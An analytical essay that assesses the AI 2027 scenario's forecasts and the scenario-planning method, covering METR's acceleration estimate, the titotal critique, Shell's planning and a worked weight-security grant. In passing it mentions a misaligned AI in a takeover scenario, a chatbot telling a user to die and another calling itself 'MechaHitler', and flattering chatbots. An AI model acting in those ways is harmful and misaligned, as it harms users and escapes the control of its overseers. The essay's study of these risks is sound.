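The authors' forecast timelines lengthened during 2025 and then shortened again. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, estimate when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to code. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April, and by August it was November 2027.

The biggest change followed a report by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems and whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

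Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, conclude that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of AI 2027. Under their most aggressive model, which was less than three months old, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4%. So on this measure AI 2027, written in 2025, did better than the models its authors were using in August 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now think that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down.

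That is a striking result, but it depends heavily on one uncertain estimate. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true overall figure were 1.3 or 3. Taking 80% of the acceleration in proportional terms gives

2^0.8 ≈ 1.7,

and the same sum for METR's range gives anything from 1.2 to 2.4. At the low end there would be little reason to call reality ahead of the scenario. When METR includes models from all developers, the central estimate of the acceleration drops from 1.9 to 1.4. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes as most informative.

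Google DeepMind has described something similar, though without METR's measurements. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in a 29 November interview the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in improving AI a major factor in its recent gains and faster releases. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs without people. A company's remark about its own products is also fairly weak evidence.

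Some readers have concluded more than the evidence supports. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) worries that people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility. He agrees that timelines should be shorter but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

### Early steps and later ones

This record makes it hard to dismiss AI 2027 just because it is a story. If narrative had replaced forecasting, AI 2027's numerical predictions should have been less accurate than those of people who wrote no narrative, but on the whole they seem to have been more accurate.

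But it isn't clear that the story deserves the credit. AI 2027 bases most of its early part on existing trends. Todd says his own early forecasts were too slow largely because he wasn't sure that the faster progress since 2024 would last. Someone who extended the faster trend in a spreadsheet, without inventing a company called OpenBrain, might have done as well as AI 2027.

Marcus's record is mixed. He wrote in 2025 that the later events would slip if agents that were great at AI research hadn't arrived by the end of that year, and they hadn't. Lifland and Kokotajlo say that AIs were by then helping a lot with coding but less with the rest of AI research. But the delay looks fairly short if METR is even roughly right about October 2026. Marcus also called a 2025 forecast by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, "pure fantasy", but Todd lists Schmidt as one of the few people who foresaw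 AI's progress in mathematics. Marcus's narrower doubt, about questions whose answers no computer can check, has held up better. The gains in mathematics and on METR's well-specified tasks are weak evidence against it.

The race ending has about five essential steps, and the evidence so far mostly concerns the first two: AI takes over most AI research, and this speeds up progress a great deal. Suppose a reader had given each step a 60% chance, assuming the earlier ones. All five would then have had a chance of

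0.6⁵ ≈ 8%.

If the first two happen, the chance of the whole scenario rises to the chance of the remaining three, which is 0.6³, or about 22%. This large increase requires no new evidence about whether training gives AI goals nobody intended, whether people would notice, or whether they could still stop it. As a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* points out, nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes seriously wrong.

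Raising the later probabilities somewhat still seems reasonable, because the authors have shown good judgment. But predicting revenue is very different from predicting a superhuman system's goals. Kokotajlo also told Collier that AI 2027 may be harder to get right than the 2021 essay because it contains more technological transitions.

### When the authors do the grading

Lifland and Kokotajlo were fairly strict with their numbers, but plot events are harder to grade strictly. AI 2027 says that by late 2025 AIs in real use no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023–2024, such as Gemini telling a user to die. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". Lifland and Kokotajlo list this as a potential counterexample but add that a footnote had excluded behaviour that users prompted, and that users were partly responsible here. That reading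 is defensible, but a hostile grader would have marked the prediction wrong.

People have judged the 2021 essay less strictly. Astral Codex Ten introduced it with the line "He got it all right", then took this back and listed several misses. Kokotajlo admitted to Collier that he was basically wrong about propaganda, but later added that the effect might be "exactly as big as I said it would be" without anyone having realised. A reader commented below the interview that Kokotajlo had been right all along, because flattering chatbots and recommendation systems influence people less visibly.

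Checking a scenario against what happened can involve the narrative fallacy in its original, backward-looking form. The best protection is to count only claims that were specific enough to have turned out false, and to have someone who doubts the scenario do some of the grading.

### The model behind the date

AI 2027 came with a mathematical model of when a superhuman coder, roughly Agent-3, would arrive. One version extends a trend in METR's "time horizon", which is how long people take to do the tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time. The authors gave 45% weight to each doubling of the horizon taking 10% less time than the one before.

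In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique, which the team answered in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025). One of titotal's points is that this assumption guarantees a dramatic result. If the first doubling takes *t* months, then infinitely many doublings take

t + 0.9t + 0.81t + … = t / (1 − 0.9) = 10t.

With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whether it starts at 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. The team replied that an AI with a much shorter horizon would be further back on the curve, so its first doubling should take longer. That's a good answer, but the result still depends on the 10% figure, and the team concedes that its thinking about this kind of growth was "underdeveloped" at publication. It also agrees with titotal that many different curves fit the past data and lead to very different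 forecasts.

The critique also uncovered a plain mistake in the code. In the model, AI's effect on the speed of research rises from 1.1x at the start to 8.5x when the superhuman coder arrives. Lifland meant to interpolate only the *extra* speed, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or about 1.9x, at the halfway point. The code interpolated the whole multiplier, which gives √(1.1 × 8.5), or about 3.1x. Fixing this made the median nine months later. This and other corrections, some prompted by another critic, moved Lifland's median in this version from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

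The authors defend the exercise by arguing that "vibes+modeling" is better than vibes alone, and say they never asked anyone to trust the model completely. Both points seem right. But a reader who found the story more believable because of the model, and the model more believable because of the story, was probably counting the same evidence twice. The story and the model both relied on the authors' judgment about how soon AI could automate research, though the model made that judgment look like an independent calculation. The authors didn't have to move any event in the story when the median moved by more than two years.

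The confusion also affects the grading. METR's time horizon has grown 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the April 2025 model that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on a graph the team had shared, which contained an error. In November 2026 the team's forecasts returned to 2027, closer to the faulty version of the model than to the corrected one. The faulty version's closer match was luck, because the corrections fixed real mistakes.

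## Using a scenario to plan without believing it

Someone can think AI 2027 is very unlikely to come true and still learn something useful from it. In the scenario, China steals Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. A security chief who reads this and realises that their company has no plan for weight theft has found a real problem, however unlikely that particular theft is. The main defence of detailed scenarios is that people can use them to test decisions without treating them as forecasts.

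The defence comes from scenario planning, which government agencies in the US and France began using in the 1950s. In the textbook version, planners describe several futures with different causes, avoid picking a favourite, and check how each decision would turn out in each one.

### What Shell did

The famous case is Royal Dutch Shell, whose planners warned of an oil crisis before one came in 1973. Wack (1985), who led the work for a decade, describes it in *Scenarios*.

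The team's first set of scenarios, in 1971, varied obvious uncertainties such as economic growth and the tax that oil producers would charge. All four futures were reasonable, but Shell's top managers found them useless. So the planners looked at what each oil-producing country wanted. Iran would soon be pumping oil faster than it found new reserves, so it would gain more from higher prices than from higher output. Saudi Arabia had plenty of oil but would earn more than it could usefully spend. No country had both huge reserves and a good reason to pump them as fast as importers would need. A disruption therefore looked almost certain, but its timing was unclear.

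In September 1972 the team presented six scenarios in two families. In the first, supply broke down around 1975, and the three versions differed in how the world responded. In the second, there was somehow enough oil. Wack's team built this family mainly to show managers how much their business-as-usual plans took for granted. One version, which they called "three miracles", needed large discoveries in every oil province at once. Shell's own exploration staff gave each province a 30% chance. Wack doesn't say how many provinces there were, but with four independent ones the chance would be

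0.3⁴ ≈ 0.8%,

and the scenario still needed two more miracles. This is the conjunction rule put to good use. Critics of AI 2027 multiply the steps of an alarming story, whereas Wack did it to the reassuring one that everybody already believed.

By 1973 the planners had dropped the second family of scenarios and were treating the disruption as "predetermined". They added two "phantom" scenarios in which the disruption came five or fifteen years late, to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too early. The oil embargo began that October.

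Shell's planners therefore did favour one scenario. Wack says they didn't know the date or the price, but they confidently forecast that some disruption was coming, and much of the exercise's value depended on that forecast. According to Harvard Business Review (2013), Shell's kind of scenario planning was never really about predicting the future, but that description fits only the date and the price. Shell's example supports finding the predictable part of a situation and varying the rest. It gives much weaker support to the idea that a scenario's probability doesn't matter.

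Wack's account of Shell's scenarios is also a success story told by the man in charge, the kind of story Taleb warns about. Wack admits that after the 1972 presentations no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios. According to an article in *strategy+business*, most companies that write scenarios struggle to base real decisions on them. Some broader evidence links scenario planning to faster growth and higher earnings, but strong firms may be more likely to have time for it.

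### One trunk and two endings

AI 2027 covers a much narrower range than a normal set of planning scenarios. Its race and slowdown endings share the same events up to October 2027, so anyone who tests a policy on both has tested it only in worlds with very fast progress, a close race with China and a misaligned Agent-4.

*AI Scenarios 2030*, by GO-Science, the British government's science office, takes six uncertainties that seemed both important and unresolved and combines them in different ways to produce five contrasting futures. It leaves out any response by the UK government so that officials can add a policy and see what it changes. *The future of AI* (2025), by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, also has five scenarios, which range from a new "AI winter" to an intelligence explosion.

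These sets can also mislead, because five futures presented side by side look equally likely, and a planner who treats them that way has made a forecast without noticing. AI 2027 at least makes its forecast explicit. But it works better as one scenario among several, and readers can easily add others by copying Wack's phantoms and asking how good a decision would look if Agent-3 arrived in 2032 or 2042.

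### What scenarios do to judgment

The defence assumes that people can use a scenario without coming to believe it, and there is decent evidence that this is hard.

Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) asked people to imagine winning a contest or being arrested for a crime. Afterwards they believed more strongly that the event could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe. The forecasters who read about an invasion of Poland may have learned something relevant from the detail, but imagining your own arrest gives you almost no evidence about how likely it is.

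The usual remedy is to read several scenarios. In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), Schoemaker suggests that this uses one bias to offset another, because people are normally too sure of their forecasts and vivid stories make them take other outcomes more seriously. In his experiments, MBA students gave wider ranges for quantities like market share after working with scenarios. But when Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) had psychology undergraduates forecast things like Chicago's murder rate decades ahead, those who had read scenarios were more confident than a control group. Schoemaker's study had no control group, and his students knew more about what they were forecasting, so it is hard to say which difference mattered.

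A later test used people whose job was to make such decisions. For *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) ran day-long workshops at American transport agencies. Planners, transport executives and other experts judged proposed investments such as highways, rail lines and ports over a thirty-year horizon. They gave their views before reading anything, after working through one scenario, and after hearing about all of them.

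Using several scenarios did not change confidence overall. At an ocean port, the experts' average confidence was 81.1% before they used the scenarios and 81.4% after, even though about 70% of individual judgments had changed.

Experts at the port who had worked with a single scenario tended to change their minds about investments to match it. When their group had found an investment useful in its scenario, 63% of the changes favoured the investment, compared with 47% across all investments. When the group had found it wasteful, 69% of the changes were against it, compared with 53% overall. Some shift is unsurprising, because the same people had just voted on what was useful. But the researchers had assigned the scenarios at random within each type of organisation, so an expert given a different one might well have moved the other way. Most readers of AI 2027 have read only one detailed AI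 scenario, which puts them in much the same position as these experts before the groups heard about each other's scenarios.

The third workshop gives the best evidence for scenario planning. Its 27 experts chose between committing to specific projects and keeping various degrees of flexibility. The least flexible option got 65% of their recommendations before they saw any scenarios and 50% after they had seen them all. This shift toward flexibility seems right, though the study had no control group and the questionnaire pointed out which options were more flexible.

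Considering more scenarios can also lead people to assign probabilities that add up to more than 100%. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts did this with mutually exclusive futures after scenario exercises, much like the suspects in Taleb's detective novel. The problem is fairly easy to fix. *Better forecasting* describes a later tournament in which forecasters received less than an hour's training a year, some of them in developing scenarios. The scenario training included making the probabilities of the options add up to 100%. The book chapter calls the programme a rare case of training against bias that improved people's judgment.

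Adding an optimistic and a pessimistic story isn't enough. *When providing best-case and worst-case scenarios can be detrimental* reports an experiment in which some people forecast demand for a product from past sales alone, while others also received two such scenarios. The scenarios could worsen both the forecasts and the decisions about how much to produce.

### Testing a policy by writing it out

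Scenarios can also be used to test a policy. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, from the AI Futures Project, which also published AI 2027, asks anyone with a proposal to write a plausible story in which the proposal makes things go well. If nobody can write one, that's a bad sign for the proposal.

Someone writing a story in which the US beats China to AGI by a year has to decide what the US does next, which the goal of winning the race leaves open. It could sabotage Chinese datacentres, offer China a licence, or just enjoy the economic growth until China catches up. The team's best example is a mistake of its own. While writing a scenario in which the US and China agreed to pause before either had a superhuman coder, it noticed that much of the technology for checking such an agreement didn't exist. It then added a crash programme to develop that technology, which also changed what the team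 wanted governments to do now.

This benefit doesn't depend on the story being likely. Forecasts of separate quantities can easily leave out how people react to the changes being forecast. Someone extrapolating the spread of Covid from its doubling time could predict both overflowing hospitals and restaurants as busy as usual. Writing the month out as a story would make it much easier to ask who would still be eating out, though the problem is also much easier to notice in hindsight.

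However, we learn more about a policy from failing to write a good story than from succeeding, because the writer chooses what everyone else does. The AI Futures Project partly deals with this by asking whether each actor is following its incentives. One reader objected that President Trump's tariffs and export controls don't look like anybody's rational strategy. The reply was that a plan can rely on irrational behaviour, but its author should then explicitly justify assuming it. This seems right to both methodical planners and sceptics, but it leaves a lot to the author's judgment.

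Whether a policy works can also depend on the scenario. The team argues that making AI companies legally liable for harm would do little in AI 2027, where OpenBrain has to choose between trusting Agent-4 and losing its lead within months. But it accepts that liability might work well in a future where the main worry is criminals misusing AI. It also admits that writing a scenario can make its author overconfident, and that anchoring on one story is perhaps the biggest risk of the method.

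### AI 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) is a full-length example of this method. The team calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the US and China agree to regulate advanced AI together, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 and gives researchers time to make it safe.

A critic can't fault a recommendation for being unlikely to happen by default. But the team also considers the plan "plausible enough to aim for", which is a claim about probability. The governments have to sign the deal, it has to survive ten years of cheating and elections, and the extra time has to be enough. A planner should multiply the probabilities of those steps as carefully as those of the steps to a catastrophe. The resulting probability could be low and the plan still worth trying if the alternatives are worse. The decision depends on how much the attempt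 would improve the odds and what would be lost if it failed halfway.

The detail has helped critics find weak points. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* praises the team for setting out what it would do year by year, then argues that the weakest part is how people behave rather than the technology. A reader commenting on the announcement noticed that political leaders seem to accept the AI safety community's view of the problem by 2028, and that the US government never considers taking over the AI companies. Critics would have had much less to dispute in a general claim such as "The US and China should cooperate on AI."

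*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* defends the plot much as Lifland defended AI 2027's, by arguing that any realistic scenario will contain some unlikely events. But if the plan depends on a *particular* surprise, the planner still has to estimate how likely that surprise is.

### Rare events and large consequences

Taleb doesn't object to using a story to get people's attention, but he worries that it may distort their sense of risk afterwards. He thinks people overestimate rare events that are widely discussed and neglect those that nobody mentions. He cites research in which people were more willing to pay for terrorism insurance than for ordinary insurance that covered terrorism along with other things. In another experiment, people who drew balls from an urn without knowing its contents underestimated how many were red, but those told that 3% were red gave the red balls too much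 weight when betting.

People who spend their evenings discussing AI 2027 may well overrate the risk of an AI takeover, while most governments and employers may still give it too little thought. This difference helps explain a disagreement that followed titotal's critique of the AI 2027 timelines model. titotal objected to people making major life decisions on the basis of such models, and recommended plans that are "robust to extreme uncertainty". The obvious reply is that most people underreact to AI, because extreme uncertainty includes a fair chance of AGI within their lifetimes, and carrying on as before is a bet that it won't arrive.

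Both sides have a point, because they address different audiences. Someone about to spend their retirement savings because of AI 2027 needs titotal's advice, but a government ministry with no plan for AGI probably needs the reply.

A harder problem is that a robust plan may not exist. If AGI is three years away, someone who wants to influence AI policy should perhaps go straight into a job close to the current government. If it is thirty years away, they might do better to spend a decade building expertise. A compromise could work poorly in both cases. But a foundation can hedge even when an individual can't, because it can pay different people to prepare for each case.

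Elsewhere in *The Black Swan*, Taleb advises basing decisions more on an event's consequences than on its probability, because people can know the consequences but not the probability. This works well for a house fire, but on its own it is dangerous for AI scenarios, since anyone can justify any expense by describing a bad enough ending. A planner also needs to know what the precaution costs and whether it would work. Combined with the size of the loss, those figures give a break-even probability, which is often much easier to use than an exact forecast.

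### Working through one decision

Suppose a foundation is deciding whether to spend $20 million on protecting the weights of advanced AI models.

Before anyone reads the scenario, the staff should write down their estimate of the chance that a state makes a serious attempt to steal such weights by 2030, by any route. If they have all read AI 2027 already, they can ask a colleague who hasn't. Suppose the estimate is 20% before reading and 45% after. The staff should then say what they learned from the scenario. If they hadn't realised how much time a stolen model could save a rival, they have a reason to keep some of the increase. If the theft has only become easier to picture, they should lower their estimate back towards 20%.

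Next they write two rival scenarios, at about the same length and level of detail as their summary of AI 2027. These need different causes, because the same story with a later date would test very little. In one, AI progress stalls and the main thieves are criminals. In the other, the US and China reach an agreement and have to convince each other that nobody is hiding a copy. The staff then check each possible grant against all three:

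| | Race, as in AI 2027 | Progress stalls | US–China agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit and log access to weights | Makes theft harder | Helps against criminals and insiders | Helps show that nobody made secret copies |
| Design a datacentre that could resist a state | Very useful | Mostly wasted | Useful if inspectors can get in |
| Keep safety research secret | May protect a lead | Slows useful work | Makes trust harder |

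The first grant helps in all three futures, so it goes ahead. The third helps in only one and does harm in the others. The second is more difficult, because it could matter enormously in one future and hardly at all in another. Here the break-even probability helps. If the datacentre work costs $10 million and would prevent a loss worth $100 million whenever a serious attempt happens, it pays when the chance of an attempt is above

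10 / 100 = 10%.

Staff whose estimates range from 20% to 45% don't have to settle their disagreement. If the range were 5% to 20%, they could pay for the design now and put off the expensive part. They should also use Wack's phantoms by asking how much of the money they would regret spending if the first serious attempt came five years late.

They then list early signs of each future, with dates. A government warning about attempts to steal model weights would point towards the race. Two years of little improvement in new models would suggest a stall, and joint funding for inspection technology would suggest an agreement. At each review, the staff move money according to these signs and update the probabilities of the three futures and of "everything else", keeping the total at 100%.

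"Everything else" needs a budget too. None of the three stories includes a surprise that nobody has thought of, and reading them makes it easier to forget that one could happen. The foundation might hold back $4 million and spend some of it on people who can respond to any serious security incident. No calculation gives the right amount, so it is best to choose it before the most vivid story persuades the foundation to commit the whole $20 million.
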